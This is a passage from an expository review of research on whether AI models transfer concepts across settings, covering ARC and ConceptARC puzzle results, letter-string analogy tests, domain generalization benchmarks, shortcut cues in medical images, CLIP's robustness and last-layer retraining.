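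The models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so their failure looks like the one Park and colleagues found, in which a model has a concept but the prompt does not lead the model to use it. But each model also had to write out 450 predictions, and the length of the answer may have caused some of the errors. Vafa and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by telling the models that the outcomes were forces, or by asking for one prediction at a time. The experiment also covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

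The full inductive bias probe would be a better test, but it requires fine-tuning a model on many small data sets. Vafa and colleagues could not do this with proprietary models, and it would be expensive for any large model. Researchers could run the probe on a large model with public weights, using the same Othello boards and orbits, and compare the scores with those of the small transformers. If the large model grouped boards by their full state rather than by their legal moves, that would be good evidence that broad training helps a model learn concepts that transfer.

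## Tests that present one concept in many settings to machines and people

Most researchers can't fine-tune the largest commercial models, but they can test them with puzzles. They can also give the same puzzles to people, to check that each one is solvable and has an agreed answer. Much of this work comes from Melanie Mitchell and her collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute.

### Changing everything except the concept

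In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell (2022) argued that we shouldn't assume a machine that solves one problem about symmetry could solve others, as we usually do with a person. Standard test sets don't check this, because their problems come from the same source as the training problems. Odouard and Mitchell proposed choosing a concept and writing problems that share as little as possible besides that concept. The same concept can apply to very different things. For example, chain-link fences, entrance exams and import tariffs are all barriers.

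Odouard and Mitchell tried this on RAVEN, a collection of computer-generated puzzles modelled on a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last cell empty, and the solver picks the missing cell from eight candidates. In the original collection, the wrong answers were altered copies of the right one, so a network that saw only the candidates could score over 90 per cent by picking the one with the most common properties. Odouard and Mitchell used the networks MRNet and SCL, which score each candidate separately and so could not exploit this flaw.

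They trained both networks on 30,000 puzzles and tested them on 10,000 more of the same kind. Then they wrote 210 new puzzles about sameness and 80 about progression, two concepts that the training puzzles also used:

| Network | Standard test | Sameness | Progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

Guessing would score 12.5 per cent, so both networks had learned something that carried over, but it was narrower than the concept of sameness. Both solved a puzzle in which every property stays constant along each row, and another in which only the colour stays constant. Both failed a puzzle in which each cell contains one shape inside another of the same kind. A rule that compares the cells in a row will miss this sameness because it is between two objects in one cell. Odouard and Mitchell did not test people on the new puzzles, so the claim that people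 would find them easy is based on their own judgement.

### ConceptARC

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell built a larger test on the same plan and did give it to people (*The ConceptARC Benchmark*, 2023). They based it on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

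ConceptARC has ten such puzzles for each of 16 concepts, with three test grids per puzzle, or 480 test grids in all. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape, and in another, the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides each grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical but only the left half if not. A trick might work on any one of these puzzles, but it is unlikely to work on all ten in a group.

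Moskvichev and colleagues tested 415 people, who saw the grids as pictures and had three attempts at each. The participants scored above 80 per cent on every concept and above 90 per cent on 11 of the 16. GPT-4, which received the grids as rows of digits, scored below 30 per cent on 15 concepts and 33 per cent on the other. The program that won a 2020 ARC contest, which searches through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, scored between 23 and 77 per cent and did better than GPT-4 on most concepts.

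Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 people from the human scores for failing the simplest puzzles or giving empty explanations, so the scores describe people who were trying. Their mistakes were often near misses. For example, one person copied an object to the right place but then deleted the original. The contest program's errors were harder to interpret and often showed no sign of the concept.

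### Right answers and the rules behind them

By 2025, models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering had caught up with people on ConceptARC. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three of these models for the rule as well as the grid. They sorted the rules into three classes: the intended rule, a different rule that fitted all the examples, and a rule that did not.

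In one of the puzzles, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the values that occur least often and returning the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. The values are digits that only label colours, so their size should not matter. Invented rows show how the rule can be right or wrong. In 1 4 7, each value occurs once, and the second smallest, 4, is in the middle. In 2 2 5 2 2, the least common value, 5, is also in the middle. But in 7 1 4, the middle value is 1 and the rule gives 4. The rule gave the correct answer for the actual test grid, so a benchmark that checks only grids would have counted it as a success.

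The table gives the models' results on grids written as digits, with one attempt each. The models could also run short programs. The human score comes from the 2023 study, in which people saw the grids as pictures. It is lower here because it counts only their first attempt.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% |
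| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% |
| People | 73.0% | 7.3% |

The last figure for people is probably a little low, because the raters could not classify 19 per cent of the people's rules. Excluding those rules raises the figure to 8.9 per cent, which is still far below o3's.

In 52 per cent of the cases where o3 got a grid wrong, its rule fitted all the examples but was not the intended one. This is good evidence for the explanation based on domain-specific features, since these rules worked on the examples but failed on the next grid.

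The models failed differently when the grids were shown as pictures instead of digits. o3 got only 29.2 per cent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent, and Gemini got 5.8 per cent right and stated the rule for 23.5 per cent. The models often identified the right concept but could not turn it into an answer, which resembles a readout failure. But they also misjudged the size of the grids, so some of the errors came from misreading the pictures.

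A model may not follow the rule it states. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing the models' stated rules with their output grids, and the two matched in over 90 per cent of the cases examined. But the rules often changed between runs. When they ran 48 test grids three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55 per cent of the grids. It is therefore risky to assume that a model has a single rule for a puzzle.

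The comparison with people is also incomplete, because nobody has checked whether people would also start sorting the digits by size if they received digits instead of colours. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the digits shows humanlike abstraction. Their results undermine that assumption regardless of how people would handle the digits.

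### Letter strings and the argument about counting

A similar dispute had already begun over letter puzzles. Douglas Hofstadter, whose group wrote Copycat, devised questions such as "If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?" Most people answer i j k m. In 2022, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles. But the ordinary alphabet is common in GPT-3's training data, so the model might have learned familiar runs of letters rather than the general idea of a successor.

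In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West gave GPT-3 and people letter-string analogies in a shuffled alphabet. A solver who understands the analogy should do about as well with any alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each puzzle. One of their alphabets swaps b and u, so part of it runs r s t b v w. If a u c d changes to a u c e, then r s t b should change to r s t v. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet instead would answer r s t c.

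On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet and averaged 75 per cent. The models did worse on the altered alphabets, especially the symbols, and averaged 49 per cent (GPT-3), 35 per cent (GPT-3.5) and 45 per cent (GPT-4). When the puzzles were harder, for example because the target string was also longer or in reverse order, the gap narrowed because people struggled too. They averaged only 36 per cent, and their scores fell sharply with symbols.

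Webb, Holyoak and Lu objected in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models might be failing at counting rather than at analogy. Some of Hodel and West's puzzles combined a shuffled alphabet with a larger interval between letters, so the solver had to count along an unfamiliar list. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code on puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, it used the code to look up the letters' positions, and its accuracy rose to roughly the human level.

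Lewis and Mitchell had partly answered this objection by asking the models directly for the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets. The models were usually right, which weakens the objection for puzzles that need only the next letter, where the models also fell behind. The objection still has some force, because naming one successor is easier than doing so in the middle of an analogy. The experiment with code also has a weakness, since writing a program gives a model room for intermediate steps as well as a way to count. If Webb and colleagues are right, GPT-4 had the concept but lacked a skill needed to apply it, which would make this a failure of the readout in a broad sense.

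Counting letters cannot explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used grids of digits with one missing, such as this:

```
2 3 4
3 4 5
4 5 _
```

GPT-4 solved 81 per cent of these when the gap was in the bottom right corner, and people solved 72 per cent. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48 per cent while people scored 77. GPT-4 could locate the gap, since it gave the right position in all nine cases of a separate check. A plausible reason for the drop is that a language model can fill a gap at the end by continuing the text, which no longer works when the gap is in the middle. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed the scores of either GPT-4 or people.

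All of these models date from 2022 or 2023, and Lewis and Mitchell did not test models trained for step-by-step reasoning. Newer models' results on ARC are a better guide to what current systems can do.

### What the rise in ARC scores means

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the official ARC tests, has released two successors to the original puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the games. According to ARC Prize's results, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the best model scored 0.50 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

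ARC Prize also gave Astra a second score on the same day, 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it can remember. The lower score used ARC Prize's standard harness, which allows fair comparisons between models, and the higher one used features that OpenAI had designed for managing long contexts. The model was the same in both, so missing concepts cannot explain the 37-point difference. A low score may reflect how the test is given to the model, as with the image models that needed a stronger blue.

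It is harder to tell whether the rise since 2025 shows transfer. ARC Prize keeps some of its test puzzles secret so that developers cannot train on the answers, but they can still train on thousands of similar puzzles, including synthetic ones. For a model trained that way, the secret puzzles would be new cases from its home domain. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, cite reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and think it likely that other leading models were too.

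In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, and used it to make 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. They trained a network with only 18 million weights on these puzzles alone. With three examples of each puzzle, it got 17.6 per cent of the test grids right. With 24 examples it got 77.4 per cent, more than any of the much larger language models they tested, though those were given only three. Narrow data caused many of the network's failures, since more examples fixed them. But the network also did well on coloured grids without training on anything else, so a high score is weak evidence that a network has learned a concept that works in other settings.

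A simple test for overfitting is to change the parts of a puzzle that should not matter. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "?" and "&", and tested GPT-5.2 on the public ARC puzzles in both forms. On ARC-AGI-1 its score fell from 77 to 63 per cent in one run and from 81 to 67 in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23 per cent to 17 and 13. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits. That seems likely, although the symbols may also be harder for a language model to read for reasons unrelated to ARC. But GPT-5.2 kept more than 80 per cent of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its skill did not depend on the digits.

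*PotARCin* also describes a more demanding test of whether a model can use a rule in other ways once it has found it. For each puzzle, the model had to write a program for the rule, judge which of five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five leading models got 63 to 89 per cent of the ordinary ARC-AGI-1 test grids right, but passed all five tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles.

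Much of that drop probably comes from ordinary unreliability. A solver who is right 90 per cent of the time will pass five independent tests only 59 per cent of the time. To separate this effect from that of varying the test, Beger, Yi and Mitchell took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test, and compared one round of the five different tests with five repeats of a single test. At least one failure occurred in 25.5 per cent of the trials with different tests and 20.2 per cent of those with repeats. Using the rule in different ways therefore raised the failure rate by only about five percentage points over repeating one test.

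Mondorf and colleagues found the same unreliability when models applied a single rule to several grids. The best language model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23 per cent. It solved 63.5 per cent of all grids, so if its errors had been spread randomly across them, it would have solved all ten for about 1 per cent of the puzzles. It evidently had a dependable rule for some puzzles, but for many others its rule was only partly right or it made slips in applying a good one.

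Both groups also found lower scores on new puzzles than on published ones. The eight language models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54 per cent on the original ConceptARC and 31 per cent on the new set. On 50 new puzzles by Beger, Yi and Mitchell, none of the five models passed all five tests more than 8 per cent of the time. The models' exposure to the published puzzles could explain the gap, but the new puzzles may also be harder. Beger, Yi and Mitchell judge theirs to be harder than ARC-AGI-1. They kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it, a much looser check than testing it on hundreds of people.

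The form of answer a puzzle requires can affect scores as much as the concept it tests. In the original ConceptARC, the answer to a counting puzzle is often a single row or column, and o3 scored 80 per cent on these puzzles while people scored 61. On puzzles about cleaning up a grid, which require the solver to reproduce nearly all of it, o3 scored 47 per cent and people 89. The counting puzzles in the new set require the solver to paint the count onto the existing grid as stripes, and Qwen3.5-27B solved only 33 per cent of them. This comparison is loose because the models are different, but it suggests that such scores don't reliably show which concepts a model has.

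The clearest way to separate transfer from practice would be to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training data includes grid puzzles. If the version trained without puzzles did nearly as well on ARC, its skill must have come from other domains. If it did badly, and training on puzzles did not improve the other version's performance on the same concepts in stories or photographs, the gain would be limited to puzzles. Companies rarely publish such comparisons for their largest models.

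First scores on an unfamiliar format are less reliable evidence about concepts. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 88 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in Beger, Yi and Mitchell's test but scored only 0.50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when that benchmark was released. Its skill with static grids evidently did not carry over to ARC-AGI-3's games, but the games also require exploration and memory, so concepts may not have been the obstacle. By September developers had had six months to prepare for such games, so Astra's much higher score could reflect better general abilities, practice or both.

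### How well people transfer

People's scores on ARC do not show that they can apply a concept in every setting. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when a ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. Only about 10 per cent thought of aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Other students first read about a general who cannot send his whole army down one road because it is mined, so he sends small groups down many roads to meet at the fortress. Only about 30 per cent of these students solved the tumour problem without a hint, but about 75 per cent did when the experimenter suggested that the story might help.

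Nearly half of the students could therefore use the idea but did not think of it unprompted. The same may be true of the language models that received gravitational forces under the name "outcomes". ARC gives every solver the hint, because its instructions say that the examples follow a rule that also applies to the test grid. It measures whether a solver can find and apply a concept they know is there, whereas in ordinary use a person or a machine also has to notice that a concept is relevant.

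Gick and Holyoak reported in 1983 that students who compared two such stories transferred the idea more often than students who read only one. Varied examples seem to help people much as white cats would help the classifier, by making it easier to see which details don't matter.

People can also know a concept well in one setting and fail with it in another. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi (*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, *Nature*, 2025). Nearly all handled complex calculations at work, and they also did well on invented market problems, but they could not solve equally hard or easier sums in the abstract form that schools use. Memorised prices, help from others and stress did not explain the difference.

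The researchers also tested 471 children from nearby schools who had never sold anything in a market. These children did better on simple abstract sums, but only 1 per cent solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. Because each group did better on its own kind of problem, the results can't be explained by one group being less able overall or one set of problems being harder. Few tests of AI models use this crossed design, which would show much more than a single score on either kind of problem.

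The study also gives reason to be careful with the phrase "human level". The people who took ConceptARC were adults in Britain and the United States who did paid tasks online, and they had presumably seen many on-screen puzzles before.

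## Image classifiers and medical systems under changed conditions

People can write down the rules of puzzles and market sums, but not a rule for recognizing a cow in a photograph or pneumonia in a chest X-ray. Researchers who work with natural images therefore change the camera, the hospital or the style of the picture and measure how the classifier's score changes. Most of the large studies date from 2020 to 2023 and used networks that developers have since replaced, so the scores are out of date, but the debate about how to interpret them is more recent.

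### Ordinary training and its rivals

By 2020, researchers had proposed more than thirty methods for training classifiers to work in new domains, including forms of the invariant learning described earlier. Their published scores were hard to compare because each group used its own networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested nine methods under the same conditions.

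Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, DomainBed, contains seven collections of images, each with several domains. One of them, PACS, shows seven kinds of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried each method with 20 random choices of settings and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

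Ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training images, scored 67.0 per cent on average, while the eight specialised methods scored between 65.5 and 67.2 per cent. Ordinary training also beat earlier published results, for example by 67.5 to 65.5 per cent on pictures of everyday objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that it did better than in earlier work because they had used a larger network, altered the training images in more varied ways and tuned more carefully.

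The specialised methods may still help when a new domain changes how an image relates to its label. In six of the seven collections, the domain changes how the images look but probably not this relationship. The exception is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label differently in each domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using held-out images from the training domains, IRM, an invariant-learning method, scored 51.8 per cent there and ordinary training scored 52.0. When they chose the settings by checking scores in the hidden domain, IRM scored 70.2 per cent and ordinary training 58.5. IRM could find a better rule, but a developer with no data from the new domain would not have known which settings produced it.

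Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted whether some of these tests were reasonable. They asked why anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to classify cartoons, when a developer who needed a cartoon classifier could label a few cartoons.

### When the home score predicts the score elsewhere

In DomainBed, ordinary training benefited from the usual methods of raising a classifier's accuracy in the domain it was trained on. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined whether higher accuracy in that domain generally means higher accuracy in others. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on images from its training domain against its accuracy on images from a new domain.

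The points fell close to a straight line for CIFAR-10 and a newer collection built in the same way, with an R² of 0.997 across 1,060 models. R² was 0.984 for satellite images from later years than the training images. For wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, it was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but only 0.536 among the others.

To get straight lines, Miller and colleagues had to rescale the axes. They replaced each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area under the curve to its left, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 97.7 per cent becomes about 2. If moving to a new domain lowered every model's rescaled score by 1, a model with 84 per cent accuracy in the original domain would fall to about 50 per cent, and a model with 97.7 per cent would fall to about 84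 per cent and still be the more accurate of the two.

Longer training, different settings and more images from the home domain all changed models' scores, but the scores stayed on the line. A developer who collects more photographs from the same cameras can therefore expect a better score on new cameras, but no better than the model's home score would predict.

This pattern seems to conflict with the cow-and-camel example, in which the rule with the better home score did far worse in the new domain. The measurements show only that home accuracy predicted average accuracy in these new domains. They don't establish that harmful shortcuts must be rare in practice, as many researchers concluded.

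Miller and colleagues found an exception in medicine. The Camelyon17 collection contains small images of breast-cancer tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect whether each image contains any tumour. Models that scored 95 per cent on images from the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model's scores over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Training the models on ImageNet first did not make scores on the familiar hospitals better predictors of scores on the new one, but strong random alterations of the training images reduced the variation considerably.

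Miller and colleagues attribute most of the shift to differences in how the hospitals stain and photograph tissue. They did not establish which feature the failing models used, but the result fits D'Amour and colleagues' account of underspecification because the models' scores on data like their training data did not predict which ones would work at the new hospital.

### Cues that hospitals leave in images

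In some medical cases, researchers have identified the misleading cue. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a 2018 study of networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by relying on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in the picture. The tokens have nothing to do with the lungs, but they can predict the diagnosis if pneumonia is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others. If 30 per cent of patients had pneumonia at one hospital and 3 per cent at another, a model could do well on the combined images just by recognising the hospital, but this would not help it tell apart two patients at the same hospital.

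In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes a 2019 study in which a model learned to identify collapsed lungs in X-rays using chest tubes as a cue. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung after diagnosing it, so a model that relies on them will do well on patients already being treated but may miss those who still need a diagnosis. Its average score over both groups could look good even if it failed to find the undiagnosed cases doctors wanted it for.

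*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes controlled experiments in which the researchers added misleading cues to clinical data. When a cue was extremely reliable in training, models trained in the ordinary way relied on it completely and did worse than chance after the researchers reversed it. Specialised methods helped in these cases, but still did much worse than a model trained on data without the cue. The experiments show that clinical models can fail in this way, but not how often hospitals' own data contain cues that strong.

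### The dispute about hidden shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the straight lines can appear even when models rely on shortcuts, because most of the popular benchmarks do not include the kind of change that would make a shortcut harmful. They derived conditions that a shift must meet to expose a model's reliance on an unstable feature, and showed that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still had the rising line.

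The cow-and-camel example shows how a benchmark can fail to reveal a shortcut. Suppose that in a new region the background matches the animal 92 per cent of the time, instead of 95. The background rule now scores 92 per cent and the shape rule still scores 90. The model with the higher home score still scores higher in the new region, so the two points lie on a rising line, even though that model uses the shortcut. The order reverses only if the background matches less than 90 per cent of the time.

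*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces its own benchmark, made a similar criticism of DomainBed, again with Colored MNIST as the exception. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had noticed the same difference between Colored MNIST and the other collections when they built the suite. Researchers thus largely agree about what DomainBed contains but disagree about whether its new domains resemble the ones that matter in practice.

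Salaudeen and colleagues recommend benchmarks on which higher accuracy under the original conditions does not predict higher accuracy under the new ones, such as those based on a pandemic or other natural event that disrupts the usual correlations. These benchmarks are useful for testing whether a method can resist shortcuts, but they cannot be used to estimate how often better models fail, because they were chosen for that failure. A hospital that wants to know how a model will probably do at an ordinary new site may learn more from a typical set of sites, even if models that do better at the original site also do better at the new ones.

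Salaudeen and another group of colleagues then looked for shortcuts inside the existing benchmarks. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that an average over a new domain can hide large groups of images on which better models do worse. The invented figures below show how this could happen, with model B ahead at home:

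| Model | Home domain | Three quarters of the new images | The other quarter | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 72% | 50% | 66.5% |
| B | 90% | 70% | 90% | 75% |

Model B does better overall in the new domain, but only because its large advantage on a quarter of the images outweighs slightly worse results on the other three quarters.

To find such groups, Salaudeen and colleagues recorded which images from the new domain each model classified correctly. An algorithm then searched for a fixed-size set of these images on which the models' accuracy was most negatively correlated with their accuracy in the original domain. The researchers used some models to choose the images and others to measure the correlation, so the result did not simply reflect accidental errors by the models used in the search.

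The clearest result came from chest X-rays. In that test, 1,800 models learned to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality from four collections, each from a different hospital system, and were tested on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the test images, the correlation between accuracy on the original collections and accuracy at the new site was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77 per cent of the total, it was −0.60. Subsets with negative correlations were smaller in the other datasets. The largest with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained about a quarter of the test images for wildlife cameras and 6 per cent for the sketches in PACS.

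Randomly chosen sets of images kept the strong positive correlation, so the result would not appear in just any large sample. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected images were not just the hardest ones. The negative correlation for the X-rays weakened but remained when the researchers chose the images using one family of network designs and tested another family on them.

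These checks establish that the groups exist, but it is less certain that shortcuts cause them. The selected X-rays differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race, and in how often they showed medical devices or certain conditions of the lining around the lungs, but the researchers did not identify a cue that the better models were using. Differences in labelling could also be the cause. If doctors at the fifth site disagreed with those at the other sites about which minor changes count as abnormal, models that had learned the other sites' standards more accurately would get more of those images "wrong". That would be a concept shift rather than a fault in the models' features.

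*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to produce a negative correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and their accuracy under changed conditions. Shortcuts are one way this can happen, so a negative correlation is a good reason to look for a shortcut, but it does not prove that there is one. It also does not show how much accuracy the better models lose, which matters more to patients than whether the correlation is positive or negative.

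Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a correlation can be misleading even if it helps across a whole new domain. They say some correlations, such as those between occupation and gender, exist almost everywhere, so a benchmark drawn from the same world will reward a model for using them, even if the model treats people badly when they don't fit the pattern. This argument is convincing where each person's result matters, as it does in medicine, whatever caused the pattern in the X-rays.

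The same team also tested newer models that learn from images and text, without training them further on these tasks. Models that were more accurate on the home images again tended to be more accurate on the selected images, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness. Neither set of images was a home domain for these models, and since many of the images are public, both sets may also have been in the training data.

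### Why CLIP copes with unfamiliar pictures

OpenAI released CLIP, the best-known image-and-text model, in 2021. It learns from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and can classify a new picture by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP did much better on sketches and other artistic renderings than networks trained on ImageNet, whose pictures are mostly photographs. According to the narrow-data explanation, CLIP transfers well because its training data covered more kinds of pictures. But that data might also have included near-copies of the test images, in which case the results would show little transfer.

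In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, to test whether CLIP does well because its training images resemble the test images. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1 per cent of the pictures in a standard sketch test, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04 per cent. CLIP did better on sketches that more closely resembled its training data, correctly classifying 35 per cent of the least similar sketches and up to 69 per cent of those with copies in the training data.

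Sketches that resemble the training images might also be easier to classify, so the researchers retrained CLIP on altered data. They started with about 200 million images, which remained after they removed most of the repetition from LAION-400M. Removing the images most similar to the test set lowered accuracy much faster than removing the same number at random. Removing the 100 million least similar images had almost no effect on accuracy, which therefore depended more on which images were in the training data than on how many.

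However, removing 50 million or more similar images takes away much more than near-copies of the test pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore designed a more precise comparison with ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet, then deleted every image in CLIP's training data that was closer to the test picture than that one. A test sketch of a violin, for example, would then be no closer to any image in CLIP's training data than to its nearest match in ImageNet.

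If near-copies explained CLIP's advantage, this should have removed most of it. Accuracy fell on some of the tests but stayed high overall, and the researchers describe the loss on the matching tests as marginal. They conclude that some other property of the training data must help CLIP learn good representations. The experiment supports this much less directly than it supports the claim that near-copies are not the main cause, because it does not identify the other property. It also relies on a similarity measure from another CLIP model, which may miss resemblances that matter.

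The deletion also leaves many drawings in the training data. A sketch of a violin may be gone, but sketches of other objects can stay, and CLIP could learn from them how lines on white paper correspond to solid things. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that the older tests used styles entirely absent from the training data, whereas web-scale collections cover so many styles that they may include the test domains. A sketch, which is a new domain for a model trained only on photographs, may therefore be a new example from a familiar domain for CLIP.

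This distinction affects what we can conclude about the narrow-data explanation from CLIP's success. If drawings of some objects help a model recognise drawings of others, broad data do produce useful transfer, and a developer doesn't need an example of every object in every style. But the model's ability to handle sketches wouldn't show that it could handle a kind of image that is rare on the web, such as an infrared photograph or a stained tissue slide.

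### Retraining the last layer

Collecting broader data is expensive, and it may be unnecessary if a network already contains the right feature but its readout gives that feature too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this possibility on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting cut-out birds onto pictures of land or water. The background matches the type of bird in 95 per cent of the 4,795 training pictures. It doesn't match in the other 240, and the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has only 56 pictures.

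Because the average score would hide failures on these rare combinations, the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of the collection in which the background matched the bird to different degrees. They tested each network on ordinary pictures and on pictures with the background replaced by plain grey:

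| Training pictures in which background matches bird | Worst group, ordinary test pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The networks that relied on the background could recognise the birds almost as well as the network that had learned without help from the background. They failed on ordinary pictures because the background outweighed the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird and the background. If a duck adds 2 points towards "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the network classifies the picture as "landbird". A plain grey background doesn't change the score, so the total is 2 and the network classifies the picture as "waterbird".

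The repair is to retrain only the last layer on a small set of pictures with equal numbers of all four combinations. This amounts to logistic regression, a standard method for finding the best weights for a yes-or-no answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining the last layer greatly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and that on standard shortcut benchmarks it matched or beat the best existing methods, most of which require more complicated training of the whole network. Retraining worked better with new pictures than with a balanced selection of the original training pictures. For large networks trained on ImageNet, it took only minutes on one processor and made them rely less on backgrounds and textures.

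All these networks were trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, so they may have already learned to recognise birds. That could explain the otherwise surprising result for the network trained without exceptions, since birds and backgrounds predicted the labels equally well in its Waterbirds training pictures. The experiment shows that the networks had the right features, but not that training on the shortcut data produced them.

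Another experiment avoided this problem by using networks trained from scratch. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to recognise, such as a coat or a dress, in its bottom half. The bottom half always determined the label. When the digit also matched the label in every training picture, the networks relied on it completely, and their worst-group accuracy was 0 per cent. A new last layer could still distinguish coats from dresses with high accuracy. It did much less well when the bottom half showed photographs of cars and trucks, which are far harder to recognise than digits. But when the digit did not match the label in just 1 per cent of the training pictures, a new last layer could distinguish even cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

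So the readout explains a large part of these failures, but not all. When the shortcut predicts the training labels perfectly and is much simpler than the intended feature, the earlier layers may contain too little information about that feature for a new last layer to use. Feature contamination can cause the same problem.

Building the balanced set also requires someone to know that the background is the problem and label it. This is easy with lakes and forests, but Salaudeen and colleagues point out that AI systems can predict patients' race from chest X-rays using features that people have not been able to see. A hospital cannot balance its images for a cue it has not noticed, but it could still collect labelled images from the new site and retrain the last layer on them.

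### Deciding through concepts

A developer could try to stop a network from relying on such hidden cues by making it base its answers on concepts that people can check. A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that people have defined, then uses those estimates to produce its answer. A model for chest X-rays, for example, might have to report fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart before it could report an abnormality. If it reported fluid where there was none, a doctor could see why the answer was wrong.

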